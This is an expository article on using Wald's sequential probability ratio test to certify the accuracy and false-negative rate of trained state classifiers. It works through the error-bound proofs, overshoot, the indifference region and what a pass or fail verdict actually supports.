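# Certifying a Trained Classifier with Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test

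## What it means to certify a classifier after training

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical method for choosing between two hypotheses from observations that arrive one at a time. After each observation, the tester either makes a decision or takes another observation, so clear cases end early. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised it during the Second World War for testing weapons. Since 2017, computer scientists have also used it on trained classifiers. They score the classifier on fresh examples with known answers, one by one, and stop once there is enough evidence that it does or does not meet a required level, such as 99.7% accuracy. Certifying a classifier here means making that decision by a method with a known limit on how often it is wrong.

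A binary classifier is a function that sorts every input into one of two classes, positive and negative. Much of the early work on the method concerns state classifiers, which predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state from its present state within a time limit. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity. A state is unsafe if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees from the vertical, and positive if the pendulum, starting there, reaches an unsafe state within five units of simulated time. A simulator can determine whether any single state is positive. A small neural network, trained on 10,000 or 20,000 states labelled by the simulator, classifies a state in about a millisecond, fast enough to monitor a system while it runs. But the network misclassifies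 some states. A false positive is only a false alarm, so it is less serious than a false negative, where the pendulum falls too far from a state classified as safe.

### The three rates

To measure these mistakes, testers draw n fresh states (fresh meaning that they played no part in training), label them with the simulator, and compare the labels with the predictions. Phan and colleagues compute three quantities:

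- Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by n.
- The false-negative rate is the number of positive states that the classifier called negative, divided by n.
- The false-positive rate is the number of negative states that the classifier called positive, divided by n.

The three rates share a denominator and add up to one, because every prediction is either correct, a false negative or a false positive. Statisticians normally define the false-negative rate instead as a share of the truly positive cases only, and the false-positive rate as a share of the truly negative ones. In the pendulum test set, 12.5% of the 10,000 states were positive. A network with one hidden layer missed 20 of them, which is a false-negative rate of 0.2% on the definition above and 1.6% on the usual one.

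Each of the three figures from a test set is an estimate of an unknown probability. Nothing about the pendulum is random, and neither is the trained network: a given state always gets the same prediction, which is always right or always wrong. Chance enters only through the draw of the state. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn state falls in the region where the network is right. Each scored sample is then a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, which statisticians call a Bernoulli draw, and if the states are drawn independently, so are the scores. It is the same situation as tossing a coin of unknown bias. Finding p exactly would take the true label of every state, and Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, call that infeasible in general. (A hybrid system is one that mixes continuous motion with sudden jumps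 between modes.)

The same reasoning applies to the error rates. For the false negative rate, for example, the score is 1 for a false negative and 0 for anything else. If the rate is calculated as a fraction of all predictions, the test can use every sample. The usual definition divides by the number of positive states, so the test could use only about one in eight samples for the pendulum.

### Hypotheses and the two ways to be wrong

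A hypothesis test uses such draws to decide whether the classifier passes. The null hypothesis is that the classifier meets the required level θ (p ≥ θ for accuracy), and the alternative hypothesis is that it does not (p < θ). The classifier passes if the tester accepts the null hypothesis and fails if the tester rejects it. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means failing a classifier that meets the required level. A Type II error is accepting a false null hypothesis, which here means passing a classifier that falls short. The strength of the test is the pair of bounds on the probabilities of these errors, α for Type I and β for Type II.

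False positives and false negatives are sometimes also called Type I and Type II errors, as Phan and colleagues noted in 2017. In certification, however, a false negative is the classifier's mistake about one state, while a Type II error is the tester's mistake about the whole classifier. Both papers by Phan and colleagues state the null hypothesis as "the rate is at least θ" for all three rates. For an error rate, that is the undesirable case, so α and β swap roles. The swap does not affect their results because they set both bounds to 1%.

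The simplest way to run such a test is to fix the number of samples beforehand. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe this fixed-sample test as a pair of numbers: draw n samples, and accept the null hypothesis if more than c of them score 1. Suppose the required accuracy is 90%, and consider two classifiers, a good one whose true accuracy is 95% and a bad one at 80%. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each wrong verdict:

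| Samples drawn | Correct predictions needed to pass | Chance that the 95% classifier fails (Type I) | Chance that the 80% classifier passes (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 19 | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

With 20 samples, a stricter pass mark makes the bad classifier less likely to pass but the good one more likely to fail. Reducing both errors at once requires more samples. Legay and Delahaye note that there is generally no closed formula for the smallest n and c that keep both errors within given bounds. Håkan Younes proposed a search algorithm in his doctoral thesis that approximates them.

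The example works because both classifiers are far from 90%. With 20 samples and a pass mark of 18, a classifier at 89.99% passes about 68% of the time, and so does one at 90.01%. No pass mark can separate them, because their scores are distributed almost identically. Testers therefore have to leave a small indifference region around θ in which neither bound applies.

Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, quotes Wald's own account of what α and β mean in practice. If the whole test is repeated many times with the null hypothesis true, the proportion of wrong verdicts will be close to α, and if it is repeated with the alternative true, the proportion will be close to β. These are frequencies of error given the truth about the classifier, not the probability that a particular classifier is bad given that it passed. For example, if a laboratory submitted only 80% classifiers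 to the 100-sample test in the table, very few would pass, but every pass would be a mistake. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, define α and β correctly but a page later write them as the probability that a hypothesis holds given the verdict, which the test alone does not guarantee.

### An interval is not yet a verdict

Machine-learning papers more often report a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in, say, 99% of repetitions. Phan and colleagues also report one, using Wilson's interval in 2017 and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 2018. The choice of interval matters when a classifier is very good. The textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, shrinks to zero width if the classifier makes no errors on the test set, wrongly implying that it is certain to be perfect.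 For one pendulum network that got all 5,000 predictions right, Wilson's interval runs from 99.867% to 100%.

Certifying a classifier means deciding whether its accuracy is high enough, and a confidence interval for the accuracy doesn't always settle this. Phan and colleagues trained a deep network on a model of a spiking nerve cell. On 10,000 test states it was right 99.81% of the time, with a 99% confidence interval from about 99.66% to 99.89%. If the required accuracy is 99.5%, the whole interval lies above it, and the tester can certify the network. If the required accuracy is 99.8%, it falls inside the interval, and the tester has a good estimate of the accuracy but can't decide whether it meets the requirement.

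Repeatedly adding samples and recomputing an ordinary confidence interval until it lies entirely above or below the required level invalidates the interval's error guarantee. A 99% interval has a 1% error rate only for a single look at the data, and each further look is another chance for a lucky or unlucky run of samples to end the test. A tester who wants to stop early needs a rule whose error bounds account for looking after every sample, such as Wald's test.

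### Why the guarantee comes after training

It would be more elegant to prove, from the training procedure itself, that the classifier will be accurate on unseen data. Statistical learning theory does offer such bounds. Phan and colleagues judged in 2018 that they are "very conservative and thus of little use in practice", and the one they write out, due to Vladimir Vapnik, shows how large the problem is. With probability at least 1 − η, the error rate on test data exceeds the error rate on the training data by no more than

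√( [ D · (ln(2m/D) + 1) − ln(η/4) ] / m ),

where m is the number of training samples and D is the VC dimension of the model, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For a straight line that divides a plane, D is 3.

With 20,000 training samples, as in the experiments of Phan and colleagues, and η = 0.01, the formula gives 0.043 for the straight line, so even a line with no training errors could only be guaranteed an accuracy of about 95.7%. With D = 100, a modest figure for a neural network, the allowance grows to 0.19, and certifying 99.7% accuracy with this D would take about 180 million training samples. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every distribution of the data and for whichever function training selects from those the model can express. Bounds that use more knowledge of the problem can be tighter, so these figures show the limits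 of this general kind of bound, not of learning theory as a whole.

After training, the classifier is a single fixed function. Fresh samples had no influence on it, so its VC dimension does not enter the calculation. A classifier whose true accuracy is below 99.7% has less than a 1% chance of classifying 1,533 fresh samples without a mistake, since 0.997 to the power 1,533 is just under 0.01. This test is crude, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 99.9% would fail it 78% of the time. Keeping the risks of accepting a bad classifier and rejecting a good one both small takes more samples, but thousands rather than millions. The training samples cannot be used for this test, because the training procedure adjusted the network to fit them, and its accuracy on them may be higher than its true accuracy.

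### From naval gunnery to classifiers

Well before Wald, industrial inspectors had the idea of using early results to decide how much to test. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* names Dodge and Romig's 1929 scheme as an important forerunner. Under this scheme, an inspector took one sample from a batch of goods, and a second only if the first was inconclusive.

Wald's version came out of the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. Coleman quotes the economist Milton Friedman, a member of the group, recalling the problem. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better and fired them in pairs, scoring each pair 1 or 0. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings, perhaps 1,000, and declare one design the winner if it did better in more than 53% of them. A Navy captain named Schuyler objected that this was wasteful, since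 an experienced ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that more firing was pointless.

Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis suspected that a formal rule could capture the officer's judgement, but doubted they could work it out quickly enough, so they took the problem to Wald. According to Wallis's memoir, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic at first and expected any such test to be less powerful than existing ones. Within two days he phoned to say that sequential tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them. Wald published the theory in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The US government had restricted the work during the war, and its catalogue entry for the reprint of the paper is marked "No longer restricted".

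In 2002, Younes and Simmons applied the SPRT to systems that behave randomly, such as networks of queues or machines that break down. Engineers often need to know whether such a system satisfies some property with at least a given probability, and calculating the probability exactly can be impractical. Younes and Simmons simulated the system instead. Each run either satisfies the property or does not, so it is a Bernoulli draw, and the SPRT determines when there have been enough runs. The approach became known as statistical model checking. Legay and Delahaye point out that it only requires being able to run the system, which makes it usable on systems too large or too opaque for exact methods.

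In 2017, Phan and colleagues adopted the procedure almost unchanged, with the classifier in place of the system. In statistical model checking, the system itself behaves randomly, and the unknown p describes that behaviour. In the classifier papers, the randomness comes from drawing states from a distribution that the testers choose, and p is the probability that the classifier predicts correctly on such a state. The systems themselves are not probabilistic, as Phan and colleagues stress in their 2018 paper. There they required an accuracy of at least 99.7% and a false-negative rate of at most 0.2%, with α and β both at 1%.

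## How the test decides, and the proof of its error bounds

Wald's test replaces the required accuracy θ with two accuracies, p0 = θ + δ and p1 = θ − δ, which are the edges of the indifference region around θ. For a required accuracy of 99.7%, Phan and colleagues chose δ = 0.001, so p0 = 0.998 and p1 = 0.996. Their null hypothesis is that the classifier's accuracy is at least 99.8%, and the alternative is that it is at most 99.6%. After each sample, the tester calculates how much more likely the results are under one accuracy than the other, and stops once the difference is large enough.

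### The algorithm

Suppose the classifier has made f errors on the first m samples. If its accuracy is p, the probability of exactly that sequence of right and wrong answers is p^(m − f) · (1 − p)^f. The likelihood ratio divides this probability at p1 by the same probability at p0:

Λ = [ p1^(m − f) · (1 − p1)^f ] / [ p0^(m − f) · (1 − p0)^f ].

If Λ is 10, for example, the results are ten times as probable for a 99.6% classifier as for a 99.8% one. The test has an upper boundary A = (1 − β)/α and a lower boundary B = β/(1 − α), and it runs as follows:

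1. Before drawing any sample, fix p0, p1, α and β, calculate A and B, and set Λ to 1.
2. Draw a fresh sample, find its true label, and compare it with the classifier's prediction.
3. If the prediction is correct, multiply Λ by p1/p0. If it is wrong, multiply Λ by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0).
4. If Λ ≤ B, stop: the classifier passes. If Λ ≥ A, stop: the classifier fails. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The two acceptance rules in step 4 are easy to reverse. Legay and Delahaye define the same ratio but print the rules in reverse, accepting the null hypothesis when the ratio is large. A program that followed their version would fail every classifier that never makes a mistake. The appendix by Phan and colleagues gives the rules correctly.

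### What one error costs

In the example, an error multiplies Λ by 0.004/0.002 = 2. This is fairly strong evidence, because errors are twice as common for a 99.6% classifier as for a 99.8% one. A correct answer multiplies Λ by 0.996/0.998, or about 0.998, which is very weak evidence because both classifiers are correct almost equally often.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. With α = β = 0.01, A is 99 and B is 1/99, so the test starts with ln Λ at zero and ends when ln Λ reaches +4.595 (fail) or −4.595 (pass). Each correct answer lowers ln Λ by 0.002006, and each error raises it by 0.693. Dividing 4.595 by 0.002006 gives 2,290.7, so a classifier that makes no errors passes after 2,291 answers. Each error cancels about 345.5 correct answers, which delays the pass by about 347 samples, including the error itself.

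Written as conditions on the two counts, the rule is:

- pass when m ≥ 2,290.7 + 346.5 · f
- fail when m ≤ 346.5 · f − 2,290.7

On a graph with samples on the horizontal axis and errors on the vertical axis, these are two parallel straight lines. The classifier's record is a path from the origin that moves one step right with every sample and also one step up with every error. Sampling continues while the path stays between the lines. The classifier passes if the path reaches the lower line and fails if it reaches the upper line.

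The boundaries are parallel straight lines for any p0 and p1. A correct answer subtracts c = ln(p0/p1) and an error adds e = ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), so both lines have slope c/(c + e). Here the slope is 0.289 errors per hundred samples, which lies between the two hypotheses' error rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. The bounds α and β affect only how far the lines are from the origin, here 6.6 errors above and below it. In *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014) plot the excess of successes over the number expected at the required level, and their boundaries are also straight lines.

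A tester could therefore run the whole test from a printed table, without calculating a single likelihood:

| Errors so far | Pass when the number of samples reaches | Fail if the latest error came no later than sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,291 | – |
| 1 | 2,638 | – |
| 2 | 2,984 | – |
| 7 | 4,717 | 135 |
| 10 | 5,757 | 1,174 |
| 20 | 9,222 | 4,640 |

Six errors can never fail a classifier in this test, even if they are the first six answers, because each error doubles the ratio, and six doublings bring it to 64, below the boundary of 99. A seventh straight error takes it to 128, which crosses the boundary. The table can also be used to infer error counts from published results. Phan and colleagues give their sample counts in hundreds. One of their deep networks for the pendulum passed the accuracy test after 2,300 samples, which fits no errors. The corresponding network for the nerve cell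 passed after 5,800, which fits ten errors.

### Proof of the error bounds

The following short proof shows that boundaries of 99 and 1/99 keep the error probabilities near 1%. It doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the stopping time, and it takes the form Lehmann (2012) gives in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*.

Let α′ be the actual probability that a classifier with accuracy p0 fails, and β′ the actual probability that a classifier with accuracy p1 passes. These may differ from the bounds α and β that the tester asked for.

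Consider any particular sequence of right and wrong answers on which the test ends in a fail. The test stopped there because Λ had reached A, so the sequence is at least A times as probable at accuracy p1 as at accuracy p0. This is true of every failing sequence, whatever its length. Now add up the probabilities of all of them. At p0 the total is the probability of failing a good classifier, α′. At p1 it is the probability of failing a bad one, 1 − β′. Therefore

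1 − β′ ≥ A · α′, or α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A.

The same argument works for the sequences that end in a pass. Each is at most B times as probable at p1 as at p0, and adding them up gives

β′ ≤ B · (1 − α′).

These are Wald's inequalities. The sum includes sequences that stop after any number of samples, so the inequalities hold even though the test checks the data after every sample. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow for these repeated checks.

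### What the usual boundaries guarantee

Putting A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α) into the inequalities gives

α′ ≤ α · (1 − β′)/(1 − β) ≤ α/(1 − β) and β′ ≤ β · (1 − α′)/(1 − α) ≤ β/(1 − α).

Neither limit is quite the one the tester asked for. With both bounds at 1%, each error probability can be at most 0.01/0.99, or 1.01%. A second guarantee concerns their sum. Multiplying out the denominators gives α′(1 − β) ≤ α(1 − β′) and β′(1 − α) ≤ β(1 − α′). When these two lines are added together, the product terms cancel and leave

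α′ + β′ ≤ α + β.

At most one of the two probabilities can therefore exceed its bound. For larger bounds the possible excess is bigger, but in two published examples neither probability went over:

| Source | p0 and p1 | Requested α and β | Guaranteed separately | Actual α′ and β′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann, exact calculation | 0.05 and 0.17 | 5% and 10% | 5.6% and 10.5% | 3.1% and 9.9% |
| Legay and Delahaye, 10,000 simulated tests | 0.5 and 0.3 | 20% and 10% | 22.2% and 12.5% | 17.5% and 8.2% |

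Lehmann considers the possible excess negligible for bounds between 1% and 10%. He is more concerned that the error probabilities may be far below what the tester asked for, because the test then uses more samples than it needs. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) take the excess more seriously in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. They point out that many trials require the Type I error to stay below its stated level, which the usual boundaries do not guarantee, and that software such as the R package *sprtt* still uses these boundaries.

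Setting A = 1/α and B = β keeps each error probability within its own bound, because Wald's inequalities then become α′ ≤ α(1 − β′) and β′ ≤ β(1 − α′). In the worked example, A rises from 99 to 100 and B falls from 1/99 to 1/100, so an error-free classifier passes after 2,296 samples instead of 2,291. With bounds this small, the strict guarantee requires so few extra samples that a certifier has little reason to use the usual boundaries.

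Fischer and Ramdas derive the strict bounds in another way, from a result called Ville's inequality. If a classifier's accuracy is exactly p0, the next sample multiplies Λ on average by

p0 · (p1/p0) + (1 − p0) · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = p1 + (1 − p1) = 1.

Under the null hypothesis, the ratio therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this fortune ever reaches 100 coins is at most 1 in 100, however long the game goes on. The same argument applied to 1/Λ, when the accuracy is p1, bounds the other error.

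### Overshoot

Both of Wald's inequalities would be equalities if the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary. Usually it jumps a little past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. For example, a ratio of 128 is stronger evidence than the required 99, but the test does not use the excess.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, shows how to bound the effect. If one sample can multiply the ratio by at most K, the ratio at a fail is below K · A, and α′ is at least (1 − β′)/(K · A). In the worked example K is 2, so with the usual boundaries the probability of failing a 99.8% classifier is between 0.50% and 1.00%. The last answer before a pass is always correct and moves the ratio by only 0.2%, so by the same reasoning, the probability of passing a 99.6% classifier is between 0.998% and 1.005%.

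For a very accurate classifier, overshoot provides a safety margin against wrong fails but almost none against wrong passes, which are usually more dangerous. The claim that the test is "conservative in practice" is therefore not a good reason to skip the strict lower boundary.

Fischer and Ramdas also found a way to use the surplus. Their method caps the ratio at 1/α, so it cannot overshoot. Capping reduces the ratio's average under the null hypothesis, so they can enlarge the factor for each sample until the average is back at 1. Their two-sided version also sets the ratio to zero when the test stops in favour of the null hypothesis, so the factor can be larger still. Both error bounds then hold strictly, and in all their simulations the test needed fewer samples than the one with the usual boundaries. The gain was small in an example with binary data from election audits, where each sample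 changed the ratio only slightly. A classifier test with p0 = 0.998 resembles that example at the pass boundary but not at the fail boundary, where each error doubles the ratio.

### Why the test ends

The proof assumed that a classifier that does not pass will eventually fail. If the test could run forever, the probability of failing a bad classifier would be less than 1 − β′. The proof must therefore also show that the test stops with probability 1.

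In the worked example, the two boundaries for ln Λ are 9.19 apart. A run of 4,582 correct answers lowers ln Λ by slightly more than that, so it ends the test whatever its value was before. If we divide the samples into blocks of 4,582, a classifier with 99.8% accuracy has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making no errors in a given block. The chance that the test continues past k blocks is therefore at most 0.9999 to the power k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The same reasoning applies to any other accuracy above zero, because the chance of an error-free block is still positive. A classifier with zero accuracy fails after seven samples.

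Coad (2020) states the general result, Stein's lemma, in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*. It requires only that the steps are independent, follow the same distribution and are not always zero. The probability that a test needs more than n samples then falls at least geometrically with n, so the average length is also finite. The lemma also covers classifiers whose accuracy lies between p1 and p0. Real tests generally end much sooner than the blocks used in the proof suggest. But no fixed number of samples is sure to be enough for every test, so a tester with a fixed budget may run out before reaching a verdict.

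### Why two accuracies are enough

The proof gives error bounds only for classifiers whose accuracy is exactly 99.8% or 99.6%. A real classifier will have some other accuracy, such as 99.93% or 98%. Intuitively, a classifier whose accuracy is above p0 should be less likely to fail the test than one at p0, and Lehmann proves this by running two classifiers side by side.

For each sample, we draw a random number between 0 and 1. The first classifier is right if the number is below 0.998, and the second is right if it is below 0.999. Each classifier then has the intended accuracy, and the second is right whenever the first is, so on the graph of errors against samples, the second path is never above the first. If the first classifier passes, its path reached the lower line without touching the upper one. The second path must then have reached the lower line by the same sample, also without touching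 the upper one, so the second classifier passes too.

The probability of passing therefore never decreases as accuracy rises, so the error bounds calculated at p0 and p1 cover every classifier outside the indifference region. A classifier with accuracy above p0 fails with probability at most α′, and one with accuracy below p1 passes with probability at most β′.

### Strength for a classifier

The test's strength (α, β) limits the probabilities of two errors. With "accurate enough" as the null hypothesis, α limits the probability of wrongly failing a classifier (a Type I error). This mainly hurts the developer, who has to retrain a good network or collect more evidence for it. β limits the probability of wrongly passing one (a Type II error), which hurts whoever relies on the certificate. Industrial inspectors call these probabilities the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. BSI's *Sequential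 sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard, lists its plans by these two risks.

Phan and colleagues' wording swaps these roles of α and β for the two error rates, which is harmless only while the bounds are equal. Suppose a tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good classifier but only a 0.1% risk of passing a bad one, and so sets α = 0.05 and β = 0.001. If the tester applies that wording to the false-negative rate, the bound on the risk of passing a network that misses too many unsafe states becomes 5%, fifty times what the tester intended. Legay and Delahaye's rule avoids this by testing the negation of a property with bounds α and β as a test of the property itself with the two bounds exchanged. A simpler method is to score each false negative 0 and every other sample 1. Then "a false-negative rate of at most 0.2%" becomes "a score of at least 99.8%", and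 α and β mean the same as they do for accuracy.

Reijsbergen and colleagues treat both wrong verdicts as errors of the first kind, with bounds α1 and α2, rather than as Type I and Type II errors, because a tester has no general reason to prefer either hypothesis as the null. Their boundary formulas still swap the two bounds, again without consequences because they set α1 and α2 equal. Lowering the bound on wrong passes would quickly reveal this kind of mistake in a program, since the number of error-free samples needed for a pass should then rise clearly.

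### Choosing the two bounds

No mathematics fixes α and β. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, leaves it to the investigator to decide which risks of a wrong decision are affordable. But the boundaries do show what each choice costs. For small bounds, B is close to β and A is close to 1/α, so β almost alone determines how much evidence a pass requires, and α almost alone determines it for a fail. For p0 = 0.998 and p1 = 0.996, the usual boundaries give:

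| α (wrong fail) | β (wrong pass) | Error-free samples needed to pass | Fewest errors that can cause a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2,291 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3,439 | 7 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 3,418 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,296 | 10 |

If a wrong pass is the worse mistake, as it is for a network that monitors a dangerous machine, the tester should lower β. Making wrong passes ten times rarer takes about 1,150 more error-free samples, a 50% increase over the original 2,291. Each later error still adds 347 samples, since that number depends only on p0 and p1. Raising α to 5% at the same time lets the test fail bad classifiers on less evidence, but it also rejects more good ones.

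A rough calculation can suggest how far to go. Lehmann adds the expected losses from wrong verdicts to the cost of the samples, and a simplified version of that sum is easy to minimise. Let q be the share of bad classifiers among those submitted, and let w be the cost of one wrong pass, measured in labelled samples. Wrong passes then cost at most q · w · β per submitted classifier on average. If the good classifiers make no errors, lowering β costs them 499 samples for each unit of ln(1/β), so the part of the total that depends on β is

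q · w · β + (1 − q) · 499 · ln(1/β).

The expected total loss is smallest when β = 499 · (1 − q)/(q · w), where q is the share of submitted classifiers that are bad and w is the loss from a wrong pass, measured in labelled samples. If q is 10% and w is a million, the best β is about 0.45%. If w is ten times larger, the best β is ten times smaller. Good classifiers that make occasional errors need longer runs, so a low β takes more samples and the best β is higher. At an accuracy of exactly 99.8%, it is about three times as large. Since q is usually a guess, the formula gives an order of magnitude at best.

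## The indifference region and what a pass means

A customer or regulator would normally ask whether a classifier's accuracy meets a single threshold, such as 99.7%. Wald's test must instead decide between two separate accuracies, such as 99.8% and 99.6%, and this changes what a pass is evidence for.

### Why the exact question cannot have two small error bounds

Suppose a tester fixes the number of samples n in advance and passes the classifier if at least c of its predictions are correct. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of a pass is

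G(p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from c to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k predictions are correct. G is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous. It cannot jump.

Suppose a test must decide whether a classifier's accuracy is at least θ, with no indifference region. Classifiers with accuracy below θ must pass with probability at most β, and those with accuracy θ or higher must pass with probability at least 1 − α. In a fixed-sample test, the pass probability varies continuously with accuracy, so a classifier with accuracy exactly θ also passes with probability at most β. Both requirements can therefore hold only if α + β ≥ 1. No fixed-sample test can guarantee a smaller sum than a coin toss that ignores the samples, which has α = β = 50%.

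The argument covers every rule for deciding from n samples, because the chance of a pass is always a polynomial in p. More samples make the curve of pass probability against accuracy steeper, but never vertical. With 10,000 samples and a rule that allows up to 30 errors, the chance of a pass rises from 1% at an accuracy of about 99.55% to 99% at about 99.80%. Near 99.7%, a difference of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy changes the chance of a pass by only about 7 percentage points.

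Every test therefore must have a weakness when p is close to the required level θ, and Reijsbergen and colleagues classify tests by that weakness. Some tests, including Wald's, give the wrong verdict too often. Others often give no verdict. A third group always reaches a verdict and stays within its error bounds, but needs an enormous number of samples. Tests in this third group need no indifference region, and only sequential tests can belong to it.

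Wald's test cannot handle the exact question either. If p0 = p1 = θ, a correct answer multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by θ/θ and an error multiplies it by (1 − θ)/(1 − θ). Both factors are 1, so Λ stays at 1 and never reaches either boundary. *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) proves that the test ends, using the fact that ln Λ drifts down on average under one hypothesis and up under the other. The proof assumes that the two hypotheses differ, because otherwise the drift is zero.

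### Moving the hypotheses apart

Placing the two hypotheses at θ + δ and θ − δ solves both problems. In the worked example, where they are 99.8% and 99.6%, the likelihood ratio can change, and the chance of a pass can rise gradually from 1% to 99% across the indifference region. The test still eventually reaches a verdict on a classifier inside the region, but neither error bound applies to it.

The half-width δ should depend on which mistakes the tester can tolerate. Reijsbergen and colleagues call it the "correctness-indifference level", the distance from the threshold below which an investigator no longer cares whether the verdict is correct. They distinguish it from a guess about how far the true rate is from the threshold, which some other tests use to reduce the number of samples. A bad guess makes those tests slower but no less reliable. Too large a δ weakens the guarantee, while a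 smaller one requires more samples.

### The chance of a pass at each accuracy

Statisticians call the probability of a pass, as a function of the true rate, the operating characteristic of the test. Wald found an approximation for it, which *Inferring About the Average Value of Audit Errors from Sequential Ratio Tests* gives in the form

L(p) ≈ (A^h − 1) / (A^h − B^h).

Here A and B are the upper and lower boundaries, and h is a number that depends on p. It is the non-zero solution of

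p · (p1/p0)^h + (1 − p) · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^h = 1.

The formula comes from the fair-game argument used for the error bounds. When the accuracy is exactly p0, the average factor by which a sample multiplies Λ is 1. At other accuracies this is generally false of Λ, but it is true of Λ^h, and the equation above finds the right h. A fair game that starts at 1 still has an average value of 1 when it stops. If we ignore overshoot, Λ^h is B^h after a pass and A^h after a fail, so

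L · B^h + (1 − L) · A^h = 1,

and solving for L gives Wald's approximation. At p0, h is 1 and L is 1 − α. At p1, h is −1 and L is β. In between, h passes through zero at the accuracy where ln Λ has no drift in either direction. The formula becomes 0/0 there, but its limit is ln A/(ln A − ln B), which is one half if α = β.

For the worked example, the approximation gives:

| True accuracy | Chance of a pass |
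|---|---|
| 99.50% | 0.03% |
| 99.60% (p1) | 1% |
| 99.65% | 7% |
| 99.70% (θ) | 37% |
| 99.71% | 50% |
| 99.75% | 87% |
| 99.80% (p0) | 99% |
| 99.85% | 99.96% |

A classifier that exactly meets the required level θ is more likely to fail than to pass. Passing and failing are equally likely at an error rate of 0.289%, the slope of the two boundary lines, which is slightly below the 0.3% midpoint between the two hypotheses. Once p0 and p1 are fixed, the calculation doesn't use θ, so the probability of passing at θ need not be one half.

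Overshoot makes the approximation slightly wrong. Causey (1985), in *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, shows how to compute the exact curve. After each sample, a program stores the probability of every possible error count for which the test is still running. It adds any probability that crosses a boundary to a running total for passes or fails, and stops when less than 0.00001 is left. In one of Causey's examples, the two hypotheses are error rates of 1% and 7%, and the tester asks for at most a 5% chance of each kind of wrong decision. The actual chance of failing a classifier with a 1% error rate is 2.8%, and the chance of passing one with a 7% error rate is 4.9%. The chance of a wrong fail is much further below 5%, as one would expect when a single error moves the ratio a long way.

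Causey also uses the exact calculation to correct the boundaries. Setting them as if the tester had asked for error bounds of 10.5% and 4.8% brings both actual error probabilities to about 5.0%. In the worked example for classifiers, overshoot raises the chances in the table by less than two percentage points, so the approximation is good enough for planning.

The correction also shrinks as the hypotheses move closer together. *Efficiency in sequential testing* notes that the actual error rates then approach the nominal ones, because each observation moves the ratio less. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes a special case in which the two accuracies are symmetric about 50%. Every answer then moves ln Λ up or down by the same amount, so the overshoot at each boundary is fixed and the ratio always ends at one of two known values. Using those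 values in place of A and B makes Wald's formula exact. Accuracies near 99.7% are far from this case.

### What each verdict supports

A pass for "accuracy of at least 99.7%" with δ = 0.1 points is evidence against an accuracy of 99.6% or less. It is weaker evidence against 99.65%, because a classifier with that accuracy passes about 7% of the time, seven times the bound β that applies at 99.6% or less. A pass therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Phan and colleagues made in 2018, that "the true accuracy value is above" the required level.

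How well a pass rules out 99.65% accuracy also depends on how long the test took. In every pass, the results are at least 99 times as probable at 99.8% accuracy as at 99.6%. If the classifier passes after 2,291 samples without an error, the results are also about 31 times as probable at 99.8% as at 99.65%. A later pass, after many errors, is weaker evidence against 99.65%. One deep network for the pendulum in the 2018 experiments passed after 15,500 samples, which is consistent with 38 errors. Its observed accuracy was therefore about 99.75%, and its results are only about seven times as probable at 99.8% as at 99.65%.

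A fail is evidence against an accuracy of 99.8% or more, but the classifier may still meet the required 99.7%. In the same experiments, a simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest training state failed on the pendulum after 28,500 samples. The test's boundaries imply that it had made about 89 errors by then, for an observed accuracy of 99.69%. This classifier and the network that passed received opposite verdicts, although their observed accuracies differed by only about 0.06 percentage points and both lie inside the indifference region.

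The same half-width is much larger relative to the stated rate when errors are rare. When Phan and colleagues test for a false-negative rate of at most 0.2%, the two hypotheses are rates of 0.1% and 0.3%. A pass is therefore evidence against a rate of 0.3% or more, and 0.3% is 50% above the stated level. By Wald's approximation, a network with a rate of exactly 0.2% passes about 31% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.15%, which meets the requirement, fails about one time in six.

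These rates are also shares of all states, not just the positive ones. In the 2017 pendulum test set, a false-negative rate of 0.3% means the classifier misses 2.4% of the states from which the pendulum falls too far. A reader needs both this conversion and the half-width to judge the risk, and a certificate with only "false negatives at most 0.2%: pass" omits them.

A clearer certificate would state the lower edge of the indifference region, because a pass is evidence that the classifier's accuracy is above it. For example, it could say, "The classifier passed a test that a classifier with 99.6% accuracy or less would pass at most 1% of the time."

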